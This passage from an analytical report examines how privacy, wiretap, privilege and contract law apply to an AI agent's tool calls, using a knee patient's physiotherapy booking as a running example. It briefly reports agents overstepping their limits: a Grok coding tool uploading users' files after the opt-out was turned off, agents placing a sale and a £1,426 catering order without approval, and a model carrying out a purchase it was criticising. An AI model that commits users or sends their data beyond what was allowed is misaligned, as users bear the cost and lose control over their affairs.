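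Adding another company to the chain of recipients can protect the user. Grok connects to users' banks through Plaid, a company that links apps to banks, and PYMNTS's *Grok Puts the AI Assistant Between Consumers and Their Banks* (2026) notes that Grok never receives the user's bank credentials. Without Plaid, users might have had to give the agent their passwords.

Users can know which service receives their data without knowing what data it receives. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes an investigation of a Grok coding tool that sent files from users' computers to a storage bucket on Google's cloud. The uploads were on by default and continued after the investigator turned off the setting called "Improve the model". The investigator stressed that this proved only that the tool sent and stored the files, not that xAI trained on them.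 Developers who installed the tool knew whose it was, but many probably didn't expect it to upload so much.

Slack was also a known service, the company's own chat system, and it worked correctly when it showed Mac's balances to his colleagues. A contract that stopped Slack from using or selling the message would have made no difference, because the unwanted readers were the channel's intended audience.

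The objection therefore holds for services that only process a request and return an answer, provided someone has checked what those services collect and which suppliers they use. A developer can do most of that checking once, when adding the tool. For a tool that posts to Slack or GitHub, who can read the message depends on the channel or repository in the model's tool call, so the readers can change with every call.

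## When the law treats a service provider as a third party

The law sometimes treats a supplier as part of the organisation that hired it when a contract restricts what the supplier may do with a message. Giving the supplier information then doesn't count as telling an outsider. Courts and legislators developed these rules for tape recorders, cloud hosts and website software, but they are also relevant to the agent's calls.

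Lawyers call the outsider a "third party", and each body of law defines the insiders differently. Under European data protection law, they are the organisation in charge of the data and its contractors. Under California wiretap law, they are the participants in a conversation, and under attorney-client privilege, they are the client and the lawyer. The search company in step (b) can therefore be a third party under one law but not under another.

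### Processors under the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 4(10) defines a third party as anyone other than the person the data describes, the controller, the processor, and people who handle the data under the direct authority of either. A cloud host that stores discharge letters on a hospital's behalf is therefore a processor and not a third party, even though it is a separate company.

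The host is still a "recipient", which Article 4(9) defines as anyone who receives the data, "whether a third party or not". So under European law, a hospital can disclose data to its host without disclosing it to a third party. The same distinction is useful for agents, because a company can be a processor and still receive data.

Whether a company is a processor depends on what it actually does with the data, and Article 28 prescribes the contract that must govern the work. Among other things, the processor has to:

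- act only on the controller's documented instructions;
- keep the data secure and bind its staff to confidentiality;
- get the controller's written authorisation before bringing in another processor, and hold that company to the same duties;
- delete or return the data when the work ends, as the controller chooses, unless the law requires it to keep a copy;
- let the controller check that it is doing all this.

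Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself why and how to use data becomes a controller for that use. Suppose a hospital's agents send queries to a search company that has agreed to use them only to return results. The company is a processor. If it starts building advertising profiles from the queries, it becomes a controller for the profiling, even though the text of the queries hasn't changed. It then needs its own legal basis for the profiling, which is hard to find for health data.

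The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities, so the knee patient booking their own physiotherapy is probably not a controller and has no processors. The companies that handle the request are still subject to the law. The search company might be a processor for the agent's developer, if the developer has the right contract with it, or a controller in its own right, and the patient is unlikely to find out which.

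### Two readings of a California wiretap law

Legislators passed the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) in 1967 to stop people from tapping telephones and telegraphs. Section 631(a) makes it a crime to tap a line, to read a message in transit without the consent of everyone involved, to use information obtained in either of these ways, or to help someone else do any of this. Victims can also sue. Someone who takes part in a conversation can't eavesdrop on it, so lawsuits over websites and call centres often depend on whether a company's software supplier counts as part of the company or as a third party listening in.

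Both sides rely on two older cases, which a federal judge in the Northern District of California summarised in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025). In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own call and played the recording to others, and the court found no violation because he was a party to the call. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in secretly on a call with her ex-husband. California's Supreme Court held that the ex-husband had a case because an unannounced listener had heard the conversation as it happened, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device". That wording makes it hard to argue that a machine doesn't count as a listener.

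The Northern District of California's *Graham v. Noom, Inc.* (2021) is the leading case for suppliers. Noom, which makes a weight-loss app, used software from FullStory to replay what visitors did on its website. The software captured keystrokes and clicks, along with visitors' height, weight, diet and some medical information, even if they never finished the form. FullStory stored all this on its own servers, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that it used the data itself. The judge therefore called FullStory "an extension of Noom" and compared its software to the tape recorder in *Rogers*. She distinguished FullStory from NaviStone, a data broker that had put code on an outdoor-gear shop's website, identified the visitors and built marketing databases about them.

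In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge in the same district rejected this reasoning for similar software. Section 631(a) already has a separate clause that punishes using intercepted information, and the judge reasoned that this clause would be redundant if a supplier's use of the data also decided whether it was a third party. The court in *Ribas* also hadn't considered what the listener planned to do with the conversation. The deciding fact in *Javier* was that the supplier was capable of using the recordings for its own purposes.

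*Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to conversational AI. According to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024), the plaintiff said that people who called Verizon first spoke to a virtual agent supplied by Google. If a human representative took over, Google's software allegedly kept recording and analysing the call. A judge dismissed the complaint in June 2024 but allowed the case to proceed in February 2025. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that the capability to use the calls may be enough at this stage, whether or not Google used them. National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025) reports that a contractual ban on such use did not remove the capability. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a supplier that keeps to its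 instructions is not a third party.

*Taylor* has the facts closest to step (c). Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in California, and an AI assistant run by ConverseNow answered, "Thank you for calling Domino's." She gave it her order, name, address and card details, and she says nobody told her that she was talking to ConverseNow's assistant. ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's, and also that it was a party to the call because Taylor never reached Domino's. The judge rejected both arguments because Taylor believed she was talking to Domino's and ConverseNow's privacy policy allowed it to use calls to improve its products and advertisements.

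The *Taylor* opinion surveys several other cases, and the results follow what the plaintiffs could say about the supplier's use of the data:

| Case | Supplier's software | What the complaint showed about the supplier | Treated as a third party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Graham v. Noom* | FullStory's session replay | No use of its own | No |
| *Javier v. Assurance IQ* | Similar session replay | Capability to use the recordings | Yes |
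| *Yockey v. Salesforce*, first complaint | Chat software for Kaiser | No capability beyond passing the chats to Kaiser | No |
| *Yockey v. Salesforce*, amended complaint | The same | Used chats to train AI models and improve products | Yes |
| *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* | Call analysis for Capital One | Terms allowed use for developing Amazon's AI | Yes |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | AI telephone assistant for Domino's | Used calls to improve its own products | Yes |

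The two tests may differ less in practice than in theory. The judge in *Taylor* adopted the capability test but relied heavily on evidence that ConverseNow did use the calls, so the complaint might well have survived under *Graham* too. *Ambriz* is a harder case because Google's contracts suggested that it did not use the calls. All of these judges were deciding whether a complaint could proceed, so they had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true. They did not find that any of these suppliers had broken the law.

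### What appeals and a new statute have changed

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, did not choose between the tests when it had an early chance to in *Javier* itself. BCLP's *Is your website violating Californias Wiretap Act* notes that the court expressly left open whether a supplier is an extension of the website operator. The court's 2025 rulings mostly concern related questions. In *Thomas v. Papa John's*, it confirmed that section 631 applies only to eavesdropping by third parties, according to Crowell's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that CIPA Only Applies to Third-Party Eavesdropping*.

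The plaintiff in *Gutierrez v. Converse*, decided that July, had used a chat feature on the shoe company's website. As Mayer Brown (2025) describes the ruling, she needed evidence that Converse's supplier had read her messages in transit, but her evidence showed at most that it could read them. A plaintiff may therefore get a case started by showing what a supplier could do with messages, then lose it without proof that the supplier read them in transit.

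In October 2025 the court considered *Karwowski v. Gen Digital*, in which users of a browser extension they had installed to protect themselves from tracking accused its maker of intercepting their exchanges with search engines. The plaintiffs accepted that the extension was a known party to their browsing but said its maker was not. The court affirmed the dismissal because they had failed to allege that the company wasn't a party, as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025) reports. An agent's developer occupies a similar position between a user and a search engine, so it could probably make the same defence.

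Senate Bill 690, as introduced in March 2025, could have ended California's argument over suppliers by barring private lawsuits under section 631 over anything done for a "commercial business purpose". That version stalled, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690*. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 ends only private lawsuits about "pen registers" on websites and apps, according to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026). A pen register records the addressing details of a communication but not its contents. The change takes effect on January 1, 2027. Plaintiffs can still bring interception claims under section 631, and National Law Review's *California Retires the Pen Register Lawsuit Buffet* (2026) expects them to rewrite their pen register complaints as such claims.

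Those claims require the supplier to have obtained the contents of a communication. In *Wiley v. Universal Music Investments*, decided on September 14, 2026, a judge held that the links people clicked and the full addresses of the pages they visited were not contents. Mondaq's *California District Court Draws Critical Line Between Browsing Data And "Contents" Of Communications Under CIPA* (2026) points out that neither plaintiff had typed anything into a search bar. There is a much stronger argument that a search for "Physiotherapist after knee surgery 3056" is contents, since it is a message stating what somebody wants. If other judges follow *Wiley*, though, private details that an agent puts in a web address might get less protection than the same details in a search field.

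### What Heppner decided about privilege

Attorney-client privilege keeps a client's confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, considered whether it protects what a defendant typed into an AI service. He knew of no earlier case on the question.

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, faces charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) notes that he used the consumer version. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and in February 2026 Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

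Rakoff rejected the privilege claim for several reasons. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, partly because Heppner had shared them with an outside platform and partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train Claude on what users wrote and to disclose it to others, including regulators. Heppner also had not gone to Claude for legal advice, though Rakoff found this point closer. He wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have acted like a trained professional working as the lawyers' agent, and the privilege can cover such agents.

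Some of what Heppner typed into Claude had come from his lawyers. Rakoff held that typing it there gave up any privilege in it, because Anthropic was a third party. For agents, this is the most important part of the ruling, because an agent may have access to both a lawyer's email and a search tool in the same task. If the knee patient were suing the surgeon, an agent could put the lawyer's theory of the case into a search query without anyone noticing.

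Some commentators had argued that typing into an AI service is like using an online word processor and isn't communication, an objection close to the one people make about tool calls. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that recognised privileges depend on "a trusting human relationship". It matters here that the recipient isn't human only because software can't be the lawyer whose advice the privilege protects, and messages to a friend who isn't a lawyer would have failed the same test.

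The ruling is narrower than some early reactions suggested. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that Rakoff applied ordinary principles and did not hold that using AI automatically waives privilege. Rakoff had no reason to decide how privilege would apply under a business contract that bars the provider from training on the material or disclosing it. Such a contract would weaken his point about the privacy policy, but Claude would still not be a lawyer.

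Courts disagree more about work product, a separate protection for material prepared for litigation. Rakoff denied the protection because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. He disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), in which a magistrate judge in the same district had protected a litigant's communications without requiring proof that a lawyer directed the work. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists *Warner v. Gilbarco* as a contrasting case that protected work product prepared with AI. The two AI rulings don't necessarily conflict over who received the material. Work product can usually stay protected after disclosure to an outsider unless the disclosure makes it likely to reach the opponent, so a court can protect it while accepting that an AI company has a copy.

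### Did use, may use, could use

In all three bodies of law, it matters whether the recipient can use the information for its own purposes. They differ in how much freedom to do so makes the recipient a third party.

- **Did use:** in *Graham*, FullStory remained an extension of Noom because nobody alleged that it had used the data for itself.
- **May use:** Rakoff relied on what Anthropic's policy allowed, without any finding that Anthropic had trained on Heppner's text or given it to a regulator. The instructions in an Article 28 contract set a similar limit, although a processor that ignores them becomes a controller through its conduct.
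- **Could use:** under *Javier* and *Ambriz*, a supplier with the capability to exploit a conversation is a third party even if it has promised not to.

For somebody choosing an agent's tools, the most practical of these is what the company's terms allow it to do. A user can't see what a search company does with its logs, but can read its terms or ask the agent's developer to read them. Capability isn't much help, because almost any operator that receives a query could also keep it and study it. Judges haven't read capability that broadly, as the first *Yockey* complaint shows. The terms aren't a complete guide either, since the company may not follow them.

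Under Article 4(10), the receptionist is not a third party when handling data under the clinic's direct authority, and neither is a software supplier that acts only on the clinic's instructions. A receptionist who copied patients' details to sell to an insurer would be acting outside the clinic's authority, as would a supplier that used them to train its own product. European law therefore treats an email in step (e) and a message to the booking agent in step (c) in much the same way.

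### The search company and the clinic's supplier

| Rule | The search company in (b) | The company that supplies the clinic's agent in (c) |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A processor if it only answers queries on a controller's instructions; a controller if it uses them for itself | The clinic's processor, unless it uses the messages for itself |
| California wiretap law | Probably a party, since the agent addressed the query to it | An extension of the clinic under *Graham* if it makes no use of its own; a third party under *Javier* if it could |
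| Privilege, if the text included a lawyer's advice | Probably an outsider under terms like those in *Heppner* | Probably an outsider too, as is the clinic |

The California row for the search company differs from the others because wiretap law protects a conversation from extra listeners, and the search company is one side of the conversation. It can learn about the knee surgery, keep the query and use it in its advertising without eavesdropping, although privacy laws may still restrict it. A claim under section 631 would need an outside listener, such as an analytics supplier that collects queries from the search page. A user who heard only that the company was "not a third party" could easily conclude, wrongly, that the query had stayed private.

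In step (c), much depends on what the user's side knows. Taylor complained partly that nobody had announced ConverseNow. The clinic could name its supplier in the agent card, which the user's agent would fetch before sending anything, and the supplier might then argue that it was no longer a secret listener. But a program reading a company's name on a card is not obviously the same as a patient consenting to that company's presence. In *Graham*, *Ambriz* and *Taylor*, a person was also speaking or typing at one end. Applying those cases to two programs exchanging messages would extend them, though the reference in *Ribas* to a mechanical listener makes the extension fairly small.

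### Liability and permission

These rules were designed to assign responsibility for disclosures, not to determine when an agent should stop and ask, and they would work badly for that purpose. The transit authority in step (a) is probably a controller, and therefore a third party under the GDPR, but it receives only a stop and a time. A cloud host under an Article 28 contract is not a third party, yet it might receive the whole discharge letter. A gate that held only calls to third parties would stop the bus lookup and let the letter through. It would also miss the $60 fee in step (d), which is unrelated to how the clinic uses the user's data.

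The consent requirement in California's wiretap law concerns whether the people in a conversation have agreed to let someone else listen. It doesn't address the decision the agent's user has to make, which is whether the agent should send a message at all.

Article 28's rule on further processors is the closest thing to an approval procedure. The controller either authorises each new company in writing or gives a general authorisation, in which case it is notified of changes and can object. Neither option involves approving individual messages. An agent's user could similarly approve a search provider once, after checking its terms, which would take far less effort than reading every query.

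The procedure suits suppliers that a company chooses in advance. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the EU AI Act assumes regulators can divide responsibility among clearly separated roles, and that this assumption becomes brittle when agents act and adapt on their own. The GDPR's roles could have the same problem. An agent that discovers a new search server halfway through a task has no Article 28 contract with the server's operator. Until somebody has checked the terms, the cautious assumption is that the operator may use whatever the agent sends.

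## Whether an exchange between machines can bind the user

A call can also create a commitment, which is an obligation or expectation on the user's side, legally binding or not. It can do so even when it discloses almost nothing, as with confirm_booking and its $60 fee. The law on this predates AI agents, and under much of it two programs can make a contract that no person has read.

### How the booking becomes a contract

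For a contract to exist, courts usually require an offer, an acceptance, something of value from each side and an intention to be bound. They judge intention mostly by how the messages would have looked to a reasonable recipient, so a doubt the user never expressed matters little.

Suppose the clinic charges $140 for a session and takes the $60 fee from anyone who cancels less than 24 hours ahead. One Friday, steps (c) and (d) might go like this:

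1. The user's agent asks for a first appointment next week, before noon if possible. This is an enquiry and commits nobody.
2. The clinic's agent proposes Tuesday at 10:15 for $140, mentions the $60 fee and asks whether to go ahead. This is an offer, because a plain yes would settle everything. If the agent had only listed Tuesday at 10:15 as free, it would have been giving information.
3. The user's agent says yes, which accepts the offer.
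4. The user's agent calls confirm_booking with the slot number and the user's name.
5. The clinic's server returns a booking reference.

On these facts, the contract forms when the user's agent says yes, and the confirm_booking call only records it, even though the call's name suggests that it creates the commitment. A gate that held confirm_booking but let messages to the booking agent through would therefore act too late. The clinic could prevent the contract from forming this early by having its agent explain that nothing is settled until the call goes through. The yes would then only state a preference, and the contract would form with the call or the server's reply.

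The user doesn't owe $60 at any of these points, because the fee is due only after a late cancellation. Even then, the user owes it only if it is a term of the contract, so the clinic must give reasonable notice of it before the acceptance, in its agent's message or perhaps in the tool's description. If the fee first appeared in the server's final reply, the user would have a good argument for not paying. A user whose agent books on Friday can cancel free of charge until Monday at 10:15. If the agent books on Monday afternoon, there is no free period, and cancelling may already cost $60 when the user first hears of the appointment.

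### Contracts that no person has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that US states can enact as law. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have enacted it. Section 14 covers step (c) almost exactly. Under the Massachusetts version, *Section 14*, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers a contract between a program and a person, as when the agent emails the receptionist in step (e) and the receptionist agrees to a time.

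UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool. They say that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, because the tool has no will of its own, and that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine. One example is a carmaker's computer that orders parts within limits a person has set. The comments also discuss programs that might learn from experience and write their own instructions, and predict that courts would adapt the definition of an electronic agent if such programs arrived.

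Section 14 removes only the objection that nobody read the messages. Ordinary contract law still determines whether the two sides agreed and on what terms.

Three other rules remove the same objection elsewhere:

| Rule | Where it applies | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Section 101(h) of E-SIGN, a US federal law from 2000 | Interstate and foreign commerce | The program's action must be legally attributable to the person it would bind |
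| Article 12 of the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications in contracts | Contracts between parties in different countries | It excludes contracts for personal or household purposes, so it wouldn't cover the knee patient |
| Article 5 of the 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting | Countries that enact it | It has no force until a country does so |

The convention and the Model Law come from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL). UNCITRAL (2026) lists six texts on electronic commerce, including these two, and the oldest dates from 1996.

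The Model Law suits language models better than the older rules do. It expressly includes non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input. It also covers any action connected with forming or performing a contract, so a message that moves or cancels the session is as valid as the one that booked it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the text avoids the word "decision" so as not to imply that such systems have a will of their own.

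UETA also has a timing rule close to this report's definition of outbound communication. Under section 15, a properly addressed electronic record normally counts as sent once it enters a system outside the sender's control, and it can count as received even if nobody knows it has arrived. The rule is the same whether the recipient is a receptionist or a booking agent. Other law determines the effect of sending and receipt, but the agent's acceptance could plausibly bind the user within a second, before the user or anyone at the clinic has seen it.

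Even the search in step (b) could involve a contract. An agent that clicks "I agree" to enter a clinic directory may accept the directory's terms for the user, including a term that lets the company reuse the agent's queries. UETA's drafters thought a person who clicked such a button, after a chance to read the conditions, should be bound by them. They also thought that someone who accesses a site without indicating agreement may have no legal relationship with its owner. A plain search query is probably closer to the second case, unless the agent's developer accepted terms when signing up for the service.

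### When the agent exceeds its instructions

The user set a limit of $150. Suppose the clinic asks for $170 and the agent agrees.

Whether a human assistant can bind an employer depends on the assistant's authority. An assistant told to spend at most $150 has no actual authority to agree to $170, but apparent authority may still bind the employer if the employer's own conduct led the clinic to think the assistant could agree. Software isn't a legal person, so this law fits it awkwardly, and the newer rules instead determine whose action its output is.

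Under Article 7 of the Model Law, the parties can agree on whose action it is, for example by joining a platform whose rules cover it. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL suggests considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The knee patient chose the agent, set the limit and gets the appointment, so the agent's yes very likely counts as the patient's, even if the agent's developer hosts the software. The patient can't deny this merely because the outcome was unexpected.

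Article 8, which countries can leave out, may then release the patient. The clinic can't rely on the agent's action if the patient could not reasonably have expected it and the clinic knew or should have known that the patient didn't expect it.

| What the agent did | Could the user reasonably have expected it? | Should the clinic have known the user didn't? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose 10:15 when the user would have liked 9:00 | Yes | No | The user is bound |
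| Agreed to $170 against a private $150 limit | Arguably not | No, if $170 is an ordinary price | The user is bound |
| Agreed to $170 after telling the clinic's agent about the limit | Arguably not | Yes | The clinic may be unable to rely on it |
| Booked 40 sessions after asking for a first appointment | No | Yes | The clinic can't rely on it |

The $170 cases are also uncertain because of how delegates described an unexpected action during the drafting. They said it was one that leads to a contract the person would have refused, or would have accepted only on fundamentally different terms, and a $20 difference may not make the terms fundamentally different.

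The table also shows a trade-off. Telling the clinic's agent about the $150 limit makes it easier for the user to get out of a $170 booking, but it also gives the clinic a reason to charge exactly $150.

### Errors, and who can undo them

Section 10 of UETA protects a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person has to report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it. If the patient clicks Thursday instead of Tuesday while booking on the clinic's website, and the site has no confirmation screen, the patient can probably get out of the booking.

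This protection does not apply if the patient's agent makes the same slip. The drafters limited the rule to human error and left mistakes by an electronic agent mostly to the general law of mistake, which usually gives relief only if the other side knew or had reason to know that something was wrong. Article 14 of the 2005 convention is also limited to input errors by a natural person. Someone who delegates a booking therefore gives up a right they would have had if they had made it themselves, and may also take longer to notice the error.

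Another part of section 10 does cover machine errors. The two sides can agree on a procedure for detecting errors, such as having each agent repeat the day, time and price before a booking counts. If only one side follows the procedure, it can avoid the effect of any error that the other would have caught by doing so. This could be useful between agents, since an extra confirmation adds almost no time or expense. But neither agent is likely to catch a wrong day if the user's agent repeats it each time.

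### Whose knowledge counts

Whether a party can escape a mistaken contract often depends on what the other side knew, a test that is awkward to apply when the other side is a program. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2, a trading company, used a program to buy and sell on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side left the market almost without orders. B2C2's program used a fallback price that its programmer had set for such a market, and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

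Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 knew it. No one at B2C2 had watched the trades happen, so the majority considered what the programmer knew and believed, mainly when he wrote the program. He had wanted to protect B2C2 in an unusual market and had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won its contract claim. One judge dissented because he thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

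The majority's approach is hard to apply to the clinic's booking agent. B2C2's program was deterministic, so someone could trace the price to a line the programmer had written. The developers at the clinic's supplier wrote nothing about booking 40 sessions for a new patient and had probably never thought about it. If only their knowledge counted, the clinic could almost always claim that it knew of no mistake. The dissenting judge's question seems to work better, because a reasonable receptionist who saw the 40 bookings would ring the patient. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to determine a party's state of mind when a system acts without review, but left the matter to judges.

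A statement outside any contract can also have legal effects. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the reduction after travelling, though it linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

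By the same reasoning, if the clinic's agent promised free cancellation up to an hour before the session, the clinic would have trouble collecting the $60. The case involved a small claim and a person who had relied on the chatbot himself, so it isn't strong authority for an exchange between two programs. The principle could also work against the user. If the patient's agent falsely tells the clinic that the patient has a referral, the clinic might fairly attribute that statement to the patient.

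### What a signed mandate records

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, tries to provide a record of what a user approved in case the user and the seller dispute an agent's purchase. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) notes that more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop AP2, and that it relies on cryptographically signed "mandates". The signature is a code computed from the mandate's text with a secret key. Anyone can check it, and changing the price afterwards would invalidate it.

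The launch version had three mandates:

| Mandate | What it records | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What the agent may buy, and within what limits, when the user won't be there to approve the purchase | A first physiotherapy session next week for at most $150 |
| Cart | The exact purchase and price, which the user approves when present | Tuesday at 10:15 for $140 |
| Payment | Information for the bank and card network, including that an agent took part | An agent made this payment |

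An intent mandate is good evidence about the $170 booking, because the clinic could have read the limit before accepting the money. It also settles much of the argument over who sent the order. But a signature doesn't prove that the user read or understood the text. In their comments on UETA, the drafters distinguished using a private key to sign something from using it only to access a system. If the agent holds the key and signs whatever it has agreed to, the signature is evidence of what the agent did but only weak evidence of what the user wanted.

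The mandates also cover only payments, and an agent makes other commitments too. The confirm_booking call exposes the user to the fee, but it may take no money on the day, so a payment protocol might never be involved. If the clinic did take payment and the cart listed only the $140, the mandate wouldn't show that the user had agreed to another $60. No mandate records the messages in step (c), where the agents may already have made the contract.

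### How a retried call could book twice

Networks sometimes lose a reply after the server has carried out the request. Suppose the clinic's server receives confirm_booking, reserves Tuesday at 10:15 and sends back a reference that never arrives. The client on the user's side gets only a timeout, which doesn't show whether the booking went through. The client may resend the call automatically, or the model may read the error message and write a new call.

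Opening a calendar is idempotent, meaning safe to repeat, but making a booking generally isn't. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, security guidance published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, warns that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP". The NSA says responsibility for it falls to the client side, where developers often implement it badly or overlook it. MCP's idempotentHint label doesn't make a tool safe to repeat, and neither does the "id" in each request, which only matches a reply to its request.

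In the example, the clinic's diary offers some protection, since two people can't book the same slot. The repeated call would fail because the user already has Tuesday at 10:15. An agent that doesn't realise the booking is the user's may conclude that it was too slow and book Wednesday at 9:00 instead. The user would then have two appointments but know about only one. If nobody cancels the other in time, the mistake costs $60.

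The usual fix is an idempotency key, a unique string that the client creates once for each intended booking and sends with every attempt. The server stores the key and, if it receives the same one again, returns the original reference instead of making a new booking. Both the client and the server need to support this. Without a key, the agent can make a read-only call to list the user's appointments before it tries again, which catches most duplicates.

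MCP's own mechanism for requesting input needs similar care, because the client answers the server's question by repeating the original call. A server that reserved the slot before asking about the fee would have to recognise the repeated call as part of the same booking.

The user's legal position after a double booking depends on whether the clinic could tell it was a mistake. Two sessions in one week are normal for someone recovering from surgery, so the clinic may have had no reason to suspect an error. Two sessions at the same hour with different physiotherapists would be much easier to undo, because the error would be obvious.

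### Experiments in which agents trade

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) let agents make commitments that people then had to honour. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee got a $100 budget and an agent. The agents bargained with each other on Slack for a week without asking their humans to approve any deal. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way in the real world.

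The company ran four versions of the market at once and told participants only afterwards which one was real. In the real market, the agents agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% would pay for such a service.

Every agent in the real market ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the other versions, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic could compare the two:

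| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more with Opus |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher with Opus |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower with Opus |
| Average price when Opus sold to Haiku | $24.18, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is even | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The median item cost $12, so a few dollars mattered. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference once Anthropic accounted for those sellers' higher asking prices.

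The participants were colleagues with spare belongings and a gift card from their employer, so the experiment can't show how agents would bargain with a company that wanted their user's money. It does show that a valid deal can be odd. One agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. If he had tried to refuse it, he would have had a weak case under a rule like Article 8, because the seller had no way of knowing that he already owned one.

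In 1999, UETA addressed the basic question of whether a deal that software makes for a person can be binding. Anthropic's conclusion that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" therefore seems too strong on that question. It is fairer on questions about mistakes and knowledge, where the rules were written for either a person at the keyboard or a program that does what its programmer wrote.

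Bansal and colleagues, at Microsoft and Arizona State University, built a larger market with invented customers and businesses. In one version, 100 customer agents ordered meals or building work from 300 business agents. The design follows contract formation quite closely. A business sends an order proposal with items and prices, and the customer's agent accepts it by sending a payment that names the proposal.

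They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and *P* is the price. If the dishes cost $11 on average, the order is worth $22. An agent that pays $10 for the right meal gains its user $12, but one that pays $10 at a restaurant without the live music the user wanted loses the $10. A booking with the wrong physiotherapist would lose the knee patient money in much the same way.

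When agents had to search for themselves, the leading companies' models did better than choosing at random or by price alone among restaurants with the right dishes. Given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. A small open model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes bought far too much without any apparent criteria, or produced text criticising its own wrong action while carrying it out.

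All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. Developers have since replaced these models, and newer ones may show less of this bias. But an agent that has it would accept the first clinic's offer, and contract law doesn't release people from a deal because a better one arrived later.

### Two real orders

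In September 2026, Meta's AI system Muse agreed to a sale and a pickup on a user's behalf. The user later found that he had chosen "Always" in Muse's permission settings. Semafor reported a second case in which an agent placed a £1,426 catering order without approval.

The Muse user had given permission, although he had apparently forgotten it, so he would struggle to argue that the agent lacked authority. Whether standing permission is a sensible way to control an agent is a separate question about the choice of gates. Nobody had approved the catering order, but a caterer normally sees only an order from a customer's account. Under the Model Law's tests, the customer would have to show that the caterer should have known something was wrong, and £1,426 is a fairly ordinary sum for catering. A caterer that had already bought the food would also have a stronger claim to payment than one that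 heard of the mistake within minutes.

A user left with an unwanted bill may want the agent's provider to pay it. The Model Law doesn't affect such claims, so they depend mostly on the user's contract with the provider. Providers' standard terms tend to make the customer responsible for what an agent does on their behalf. Musk's promise to refund users for Grok Bot's mistakes was more generous, but a refund from the provider wouldn't cancel the order or the user's debt to the caterer.

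### Expectations that bind only socially

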